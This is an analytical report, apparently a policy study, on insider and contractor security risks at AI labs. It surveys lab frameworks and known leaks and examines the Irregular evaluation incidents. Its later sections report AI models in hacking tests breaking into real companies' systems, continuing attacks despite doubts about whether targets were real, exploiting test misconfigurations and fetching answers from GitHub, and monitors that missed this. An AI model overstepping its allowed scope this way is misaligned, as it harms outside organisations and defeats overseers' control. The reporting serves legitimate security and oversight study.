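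Anthropic's plan for itself is narrower. It intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. Such a system could cover an office in London as easily as one in California, if local law allows the monitoring. Unlike the industry recommendation, the plan does not mention contractors. The METR evaluators, who are getting "employee-like access", may well fall under the same logging, but Anthropic has not said so in the policy.

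The July revision also restricted who sees Anthropic's complete Risk Reports. The company had previously promised to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. Partly because it has grown so much, it now guarantees complete copies to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. This limits what a careless or disloyal employee can reveal, but it also means fewer people can notice a flaw in the full analysis. Anthropic has no rule about how many of the employees who get complete copies should work abroad.

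### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, argues that the framework's security principles are too general to tell what level of security they imply, and that the framework lacks accountability.

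The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is more specific about people. It explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI screens and trains "personnel" (a term that explicitly includes contractors), monitors for unusual activity, and requires several people to approve access to the weights. The framework doesn't specify how thorough the screening is, how often OpenAI repeats it, whether cloud companies' staff count as contractors, or what the company does where background records are hard to obtain.

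OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection for weights, more monitoring, and "recommended security controls" for outside testing partners running riskier evaluations. A recommendation is weaker than a condition of access, although OpenAI could make the controls compulsory through its contracts.

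Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the breach and the Astra findings as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and still linked to the company's April 2025 framework.

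Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. For models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, it recommended security roughly in line with SL2, which does not cover insider threats. For models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research, it recommended SL3 or SL4. DeepMind's London staff would therefore come under an insider standard only for models in the second group.

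Meta and xAI were less specific in their 2025 frameworks. Meta planned to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts, but this did not set a standard for vetting them. xAI aimed to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". That could include a disgruntled employee, but not one working for a foreign intelligence service.

### What European and Californian rules require

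The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, companies must include insiders among the threats they plan for. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them. They must also keep a register of the devices and locations where they store those weights. The background-check duty depends on a person's access, not on their employer or country. It would apply to a contractor in India who could change a model's weights, but not to a labeller in Nairobi without that access. A lab would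 still have to decide what counts as an adequate check in each country.

Under the Code, OpenAI also names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most powerful models in the EU, and that company's board oversees the risks they pose there. Legal responsibility in the EU therefore lies with a company in Dublin, although OpenAI's main research offices are in San Francisco and London.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Employees are surely "internal parties", but the law does not specify background checks or set separate rules for contractors or overseas staff. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives published commitments some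 legal force but also gives companies a reason to keep them general.

| | Insiders | Contractors and cloud staff | Location of staff | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Plans to monitor people and AI systems, with no promise to stop sophisticated insiders | Contractors appear only in industry recommendations; cloud staff not addressed | Not mentioned | An outside firm reviews procedures about once a year |
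| OpenAI, May 2026 | Personnel | Contractors included; cloud staff not addressed | Not mentioned | Internal and outside security assessments |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft standard | Everyone with a job at the lab, graded by access | Outside developers graded; suppliers' staff escorted | Sites may be far apart; vetting abroad unresolved | The lab certifies its own secure rooms |
| EU Code of Practice | People who have or could obtain access to unreleased weights | Contractors included | Register covers where weights are, not where staff are | The EU's AI Office |
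| California's SB 53 | "Internal parties" | Not specified | Not mentioned | The attorney general can sue |

Anthropic's yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures would stop a thief. The company must also get an outside review of its Risk Report if a model can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Those reviewers can examine the company's reasoning about risk, including security. OpenAI's audits under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two general standards for information security, provide evidence that controls exist and work as described, but they were not designed to show whether a lab could stop an employee recruited by a state.

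### What level have labs reached?

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns a RAND level to the company's present security. Outside estimates rely heavily on judgement. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, put its fictional leading lab at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. The lab was based on real companies, none of which the forecasters audited. If the estimate was right, the leading labs had not yet reached SL3, the first level that covers insiders, when OpenAI already had researchers in London.

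Newer evidence shows that the labs' security work is unfinished. Anthropic's plan for models that can automate research includes "moonshot" projects to find unprecedented ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched these projects, which suggests that it did not yet have such protection. When OpenAI tightened its rules in August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, so some of its activities had fallen short of the security it thought the model needed. It did not disclose whether the paused work was in San Francisco, at an overseas office or with a contractor.

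## Who has leaked or stolen from AI labs so far?

Few leaks or thefts from AI companies are publicly known. The seven best-known cases involve two employees in California, one convicted and one accused; two sets of model weights that people outside the lab posted online; and three failures at contractors. The accused employee's case is the only one in which the company's own monitoring clearly uncovered the leak.

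### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in California in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account for about a year, starting on 21 May 2022.

He took designs for chips and supercomputers. According to the department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the system that coordinates thousands of them. The announcement does not mention model weights. A company with these documents might build a better machine for training models, but it would still have to train the models itself.

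He copied text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. This worked, according to an account of the trial in The Wire China, because Google's software looked for clues such as a document's author or the folder it came from, and copying and pasting removed them. His uploads were also a tiny part of the roughly six million uploads and downloads the software tracked each day.

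Ding was meanwhile building a career in China. A Beijing startup offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, and he was in China from late October 2022 to late March. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would copy and improve on Google's computing platform. Google did not know about the startup or Zhisuan.

Google had a good chance to stop Ding in December 2023, when it noticed he had uploaded more files. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding took the call in a dark room in China, where it was one in the morning. He denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. By then, Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

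Ding had also given his badge to an intern, who scanned it so that he seemed to be at the office. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google's protections included an alert for anyone whose badge and internet address were in different places. The trial revealed that Google had not noticed the mismatch.

About three weeks after the call, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour. It then searched his older records and found the uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

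In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood and carried up to ten years each, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October, while Ding was appealing against his conviction, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with the startup programme that had backed it, Voice of America reported in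 *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

How much harm he did is uncertain. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. Their expert witnesses thought the documents would let a rival skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. But a defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could use them to reproduce even parts of the system.

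The two sides also disagreed about how many people could read the files. Prosecutors had alleged that only employees whose work required it had access to the secrets. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents in question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyers wanted to show that Google had not treated the documents as secrets, so they had reason to choose the most striking figure. The jury still convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets, but its verdict did not settle how widely Google had shared them.

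### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li, a Chinese national living in Mountain View, California, was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. He helped train Grok and had access to parts of the system. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account on 25 July 2025, after accepting a job at OpenAI. He resigned three days later.

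xAI found the transfer on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, 17 days after it happened and ten days after his last day at work. According to xAI, he had deleted records and renamed files to hide what he had done, then admitted it in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. He also changed the password to the account that held the files and later told xAI, through his lawyer, that he could not remember it. The company therefore knew about the leak but could not check whether he had made more copies.

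xAI had passed a SOC 2 security audit. It also ran background checks, trained its staff in handling data and used software meant to prevent leaks. If its account is right, none of this stopped one of its most trusted engineers, although the software did record what he did.

Press reports and legal commentary describe the material Li allegedly took as source code and don't suggest that he took Grok's weights. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, recounts the allegation that he uploaded xAI's entire code base. In September 2025, a judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer before he started. He was also facing a criminal investigation that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

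xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which Judge Rita Lin dismissed for the final time on 15 June 2026. She held that asking a new recruit about past work did not amount to encouraging theft. That ruling did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) recalls xAI's case against him but reports no verdict or settlement in it, so the claims against him remain allegations.

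xAI made a similar accusation against a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who it alleged had copied source code before joining OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's account does not give his place of work, so his case is left out of the comparison below.

### The weights of LLaMA and a Mistral model

Both known leaks of model weights began with a lab giving copies to outsiders. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights but could use the models only for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the weights.

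Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. An approved researcher is the most obvious suspect, but someone could also have obtained the files from a researcher's computer. Meta had some copies taken down but could not recall the rest, and people were soon running the smaller versions on ordinary laptops. Meta later chose to publish the weights of LLaMA's successor, so the leak harmed it less than a similar leak would harm OpenAI or Anthropic.

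The second leak affected Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best commercial model. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that miqu was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

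Mensch did not name the customer or its country. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company identify whose copy has leaked. A watermark cannot stop anyone from using the leaked model, but it may make future customers more careful.

Meta and Mistral had already given the leaked files to others, so nobody had to break into either lab. Once the files were shared, a single careless recipient could expose the weights. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers instead use the models by sending requests to a server, without receiving the weights.

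### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using it.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the systems of one of its vendors. It said it had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

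An unnamed member of the group gave Bloomberg the remaining details. This person worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group reportedly guessed where Mythos was online from the way Anthropic had labelled earlier models, using details exposed in a breach at another contractor, Mercor. The source said the group got in on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for hacking. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which support the claim that the group had access but don't establish that its use was harmless.

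If the source's account is accurate, the contractor's employee had permission to test some models, and that was enough to reach one the employee had no permission to use. This would make the case evidence about excessive access. It is not evidence about offshoring, because neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg disclosed where the employee worked.

There is no sign that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing accounts or changing the vendor's permissions, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But the group had access for about two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and Anthropic responded publicly only after a journalist asked about it.

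### Mercor and Scale AI

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI labs. In March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software package that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Mercor confirmed about a week later that it was one of thousands of companies affected. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken several terabytes of Mercor's data.

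The breach put workers' personal details at risk, and possibly the labs' instructions and training material. Those instructions are valuable because they show which skills a lab is trying to teach its models and how it judges the answers. *Wired* reported in early April that Meta had indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor, while OpenAI was investigating its exposure but had not stopped its projects. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data.

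People assigned to Meta's projects could not record paid hours during the pause, so they bore much of the cost of a failure they had not caused. That gives contract workers a reason to keep quiet about the next one. The attackers were outsiders, so Mercor is not an insider case in the usual sense, but it belongs in the comparison because the labs' material would not have been at risk if they had not given it to a contractor.

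Scale AI, another San Francisco company that supplies training data, exposed clients' information without being attacked. In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that the company kept instructions for clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The journalists examined 85 of these documents, which contained thousands of pages about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some were marked confidential, and strangers could edit some of them. Others listed workers' private email addresses and details of their pay.

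Public links make it easy to instruct a large, changing workforce, because nobody has to set up an account for each new person. Scale said it would investigate, and it disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed. It is unclear how long the documents had been public or whether any of the clients' rivals had read them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Employment status | Country | What got out | How it came to light |
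|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Employee | United States, with long stays in China | Chip and supercomputer designs | Outside tip, 19 months after the first upload |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Employee | United States | Source code and other confidential files | Log review, after 17 days |
| LLaMA, Meta | Unknown; Meta had given the weights to outside researchers | Unknown | Model weights | Public post, about a week after release |
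| Mistral | Customer's employee | Not disclosed | Weights of an older model | Public post, confirmed within days |
| Mythos, Anthropic | Contractor's worker, according to Bloomberg's source | Not disclosed | Use of a restricted model | Journalist, after about two weeks |
| Mercor | Contractor firm, attacked by outsiders | US company with workers in several countries | Workers' data and possibly clients' training material | Company statement, about a week after the attack |
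| Scale AI | Contractor firm | US company with workers in many countries | Clients' instructions and workers' data | Journalists; length of exposure unknown |

### Do overseas staff leak more?

The cases don't show whether overseas staff leak more. Both employees worked in California. In the LLaMA, Mistral and Mythos cases, the country of the person responsible is unknown. Mercor and Scale AI employ people abroad, but nobody has shown that those workers caused either failure.

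Two cases are too few to show whether people working abroad are more likely to steal, even if the difference is large. Suppose a fifth of the people with access to secrets work abroad and are no more likely to steal than anyone else. The chance that two unrelated thieves would both work in the home country is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If people abroad were twice as likely to steal, they would commit a third of the thefts, and the chance would still be 44%. If they were four times as likely, it would be 25%.

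There appears to be no public case of anyone taking closed weights (weights that a lab keeps to itself) from a lab's overseas office. The closest case is the leak of a model Mistral had not published, but those weights came from a customer.

This absence is weak evidence that such offices are safe. OpenAI had only about 30 researchers in London in February 2026. If all of them could copy the weights, and each had the 0.05% yearly chance of doing so assumed earlier, the chance of a theft there would be about 1.5% a year. A few years without a theft would be likely whether the office was as safe as headquarters or several times more dangerous.

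Ding's case shows that a foreign connection can matter even when no foreign office is involved. He was officially a California employee, and Google did not realise he was in China raising money, although its investigator had the impression during the December call that he was not in the office. A company that relies on stricter rules for staff abroad therefore needs to know where its staff are.

A job change links the two cases more clearly than location does. Ding made his first upload in the same month as his first call with the head of the Beijing startup that later hired him. Li had already accepted OpenAI's offer when, according to xAI, he copied xAI's files. Ding signed a false statement that he had kept nothing, and so did Li if xAI's allegations are true. Bribery, a known problem among offshore staff in other industries, does not feature in either case. Li also had money of his own,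 having just sold about $7 million of xAI shares.

### Do contractors leak different things?

The second claim fits the cases better. The two employees took, or allegedly took, technical know-how in the form of code and designs. The contractors exposed instructions, training material, workers' details and, in the Mythos case, access to a model. The two leaked sets of weights came from copies that a lab had given to researchers or customers.

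Access explains this pattern more simply than employment status does. An engineer like Ding has chip designs to steal, and a worker who grades answers for Scale AI doesn't. Meta's researchers and Mistral's customers could leak weights because they had the files. The Mythos case is a reason not to treat contractors as low-risk, because an evaluator with more access can expose something much more dangerous than a page of instructions.

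The leaks also happened in different ways. Ding copied files deliberately, and xAI alleges that Li did too. Scale AI's careless working practices left its documents exposed, and Mercor's attackers got in through third-party software. Vetting workers more thoroughly would not have prevented the Scale AI or Mercor leaks. But the contrast between dishonest employees and careless contractors may partly reflect how cases become public, since prosecutors and employers take individuals to court while journalists look for badly protected systems.

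### Why the known cases mislead

Most of these cases became public because the people involved drew attention to what they were doing. Ding advertised his plans on a stage, the people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model posted them publicly, and a member of the Mythos group talked to a journalist. A competent intelligence service would avoid such attention. If it copied a lab's weights through an employee and used them quietly, the lab might never find out, and the theft would be missing from the table.

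Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. According to The Wire China, the US Justice Department was looking for cases of Chinese economic espionage involving important technology at important companies, and Ding's was a close fit. An earlier American campaign against Chinese espionage produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Both employees in the table are Chinese nationals, but two cases that reached American courts are almost no evidence of how often people of any nationality steal.

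Location also affects which cases become public. American court files are largely open, so the details of Ding's uploads and Li's share sales are available. If a lab caught an employee copying files in Bengaluru or Dublin, it might dismiss the person quietly or go to a court that American reporters rarely follow. Overseas offices would then look safer in the public record than they are.

Companies often have little reason to sue at home, either. In California, the victim must show that a new employer acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret, because possessing it is not enough to make the employer liable. Beck Reed Riden points out that it would be hard to prove a stolen file had improved a rival's model, since even the people who build such models don't fully understand how they work. A researcher who memorizes a training method and takes no files leaves even less evidence. When his future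 employer asked about Google's internal library in 2022, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

The main obstacle to comparing groups is that no lab publishes how many people have access to each kind of secret. Ten leaks among 10,000 people is the same rate as one leak among 1,000, but a list of cases would show only that the first group had ten times as many leaks. To compare overseas and home staff fairly, researchers would need to know how many people in each place had similar access, how long they had it, and how closely the lab monitored them.

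If 160,000 people could open the documents, the figure given at Ding's trial, and each had a 0.05% chance of stealing them in a given year, Google should have expected about 80 thieves a year. Only Ding is publicly known. The assumed rate may be far too high for chip documents that few employees could sell or use, or Google may have missed other thefts, as it missed Ding's for 19 months.

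## What happens when an outside firm runs the evaluations?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems while Irregular, the security company founded in Israel, was testing the models' hacking abilities. Irregular's test machines had live internet access, although the models were told they did not, and nobody noticed for months. Unlike the thefts from Google or the alleged theft from xAI, the case involved no dishonest employee. The victims were outside organisations, and there is no evidence that any lab lost secrets.

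### Why labs hire outside evaluators

A lab has a commercial interest in favourable results, so its own tests may not convince governments or customers. It can't publish all the evidence either, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an alternative in which outsiders see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models, to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Irregular may not fully meet the last condition, since the labs it tests are its customers.

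Labs also want a wider range of tests than they can build themselves. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluation, in February 2025, used a public set of 40 challenges. As models improved, the company needed harder and more varied tests, and outside partners supplied some of them.

Building such tests takes specialised skills. Irregular creates imitation company networks based on the methods of real attackers, then runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. A lab needs this service only in bursts, so it makes sense for several labs to share a supplier, but a flaw in that supplier's tests can affect all of them.

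### What went wrong in Irregular's tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine on a simulated network and find hidden information (the "flag"). Labs switch off some safeguards for these exercises, so the main protection for people outside the test is the network's isolation.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. When some models failed to reach their fictional targets, they searched the real internet.

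In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target a name that matched a real website. In four attempts at the exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

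Anthropic discovered these incidents only because of an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its own records. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

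The search had missed some records. While collecting material for an outside review in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. That brought the total to seven runs, and the oldest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what its models wrote and did) from many kinds of testing and training, and found no other case as serious.

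### Who should have checked what

Irregular and Anthropic each had several chances to prevent the break-ins or catch them early.

| Question | Who could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Can the test machines reach the internet? | Both companies | Neither knew that they could |
| Do the model's instructions match the set-up? | Both, by comparing notes | Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access |
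| Does the fictional company's name belong to a real one? | Irregular | Its check missed a little-known website |
| Does the model know which targets are off limits? | Both, when agreeing the test | Anthropic's instructions did not say |
| Is the model attacking a real system? | Both | Neither had monitoring that caught it at the time |

It should have been easy to check first that the test machines had no internet access, by having a program on each one try to open an ordinary web page before the exercise began. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

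Monitoring was harder because, as Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains, the company's logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software raises alarms about behaviour the test is supposed to produce. Real targets came up in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. It has not disclosed the sample's size, but a small sample would probably have missed the problem. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six affected runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

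It is less clear why the machines were online at all. Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular, and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding would mean that Irregular had meant to allow internet access and Anthropic hadn't realised, while a misconfiguration would mean that Irregular had meant to block it and failed. Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about the open connection points to a misconfiguration. But Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which would mainly help prevent misunderstandings.

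### Four labs, four announcements

Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July and disclosed it publicly on 30 July. OpenAI had published an account by 5 August, when Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted from it. Meta confirmed its case the same week. Google was last, acknowledging on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, so Google seems to have known roughly seven weeks before the public did. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) describes asking Irregular in early August whether it had other affected clients. The company declined to answer because its investigation was still going on.

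Irregular later wrote that it had waited to publish its account until after public comments from "all relevant customers". But the account was online by mid-August, a month before Google's confirmation.

Client confidentiality normally protects labs, since a testing company that talks freely about one customer may reveal that customer's secrets to another. In this case it also hid the fact that models from several labs had attacked the same website. Each lab could see its own runs, but only Irregular was in a position to connect them. For weeks the public heard about what looked like separate failures at separate labs. Constantin argues that a single faulty test environment is a problem with how labs manage suppliers, whereas four labs losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do.

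The companies also described the cause differently. OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfiguration of Irregular's test environment. Irregular blamed the name clash on human error and most of the rest on problems with internet controls. It also said the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios. The name clash explains only one of those incidents.

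In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought it had been too quick to accept what Claude wrote. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

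These experiments weaken the case for blaming only the supplier. Irregular's open connection made the break-ins possible, but a better-behaved model would have stopped sooner. Anthropic is responsible for its models' training, wherever the tests take place.

### Did distance cause the failure?

The division of work between the companies explains much of what happened. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular ran the machines, so each could be wrong about the other's half of the test. Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap. In the spring, the company had launched a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

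There is no comparable evidence about the boundary between countries. Irregular has offices in both Israel and the United States, and neither it nor Anthropic has disclosed which office built or supervised the tests. Neither company mentions time zones, language or foreign law as a cause. California and Israel are ten hours apart, so a question about the set-up could have gone unanswered overnight during a 48-hour test, but this is speculation. An American supplier could have made the same mistakes with the same division of work.

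Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own incident when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute is also outside Anthropic and the United States, but it had deliberately given the model internet access. The two cases have too little in common to suggest that foreign evaluators are the problem. A better comparison would be with evaluation work at OpenAI's London office, which crosses a border but stays within one company. That comparison would require incident records for each office.

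Weak monitoring inside the labs is the remaining explanation, and Anthropic has admitted to lapses that involved no supplier. In August, it disclosed that faulty settings had caused it to train models on their own written reasoning in some runs, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking. Its reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. Some of its newer monitoring also failed in trials that Anthropic described in September. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a test missed the Mythos 5 attack because they concluded from it that the environment was simulated, though monitors that watch a test live did catch such behaviour.

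Those lapses show that Anthropic's own checks could fail without a supplier's involvement. But all four incidents that it found in its records happened in a supplier's tests, and the lapses don't show that Anthropic would have left a supposedly sealed network open. The closest evidence on that question is Anthropic's August check of its own test environments, which found various misconfigurations that models had made use of. None had led to a break-in elsewhere. This favours keeping tests in-house, but only modestly, because the check covered recent evaluations and Anthropic may have been lucky.

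Other labs' accidents had different causes. ComplexDiscovery contrasts the open connections in the Anthropic and Meta cases with the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw. It also describes a test in which a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot fetched the answers from GitHub because its list of permitted websites was too broad. Bringing every evaluation in-house would not prevent failures like these.

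The most likely explanation is that dividing the work between two companies made it easier for the instructions and the machines to conflict, and that weak monitoring let the problem last for months. Nothing published so far shows that Irregular's Israeli connection contributed.

An independent investigation may provide a firmer answer. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. In late November, METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents, although the list was incomplete.

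Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run cybersecurity evaluations safely. According to Semafor's source, the firm has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Anthropic has resumed outside cybersecurity testing under new rules. Before each evaluation, partners must confirm that the environment is sealed and tell the model which targets are off limits, and they must watch its actions as they happen. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests, which suggests that it does not think the problem is limited to suppliers.

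### Bringing the evaluators inside

Labs can also narrow the gap by bringing evaluators into their own offices. Anthropic is doing this with a team from METR, whose "employee-like access" it announced on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what qualifies.

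METR's recent reviews give some idea of what an evaluator gains from better access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal copy of that report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication. Even so, the copy contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

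Anthropic also supplied extensive unpublished data for a second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for that judgement.

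The public learns less than the evaluators do. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe much of the missing evidence, but readers have to trust its description.

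Embedding also creates new insiders. Anthropic has not said whether any of the six can copy model weights. If they all could, and each had the 0.05% yearly chance of stealing them assumed earlier, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk. That is small compared with the risk from hundreds of employees with the same access. The added risk could grow as more organisations join, and some tests may require more access than METR has. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that reproducing a test may require the weights.

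Research secrets may be a bigger worry, because METR also works with Anthropic's rivals. In March one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October another METR employee published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. A spy inside METR might therefore learn about weaknesses at two labs.

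METR (2026) limits this danger by letting only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees go through background checks and practise deflecting awkward questions.

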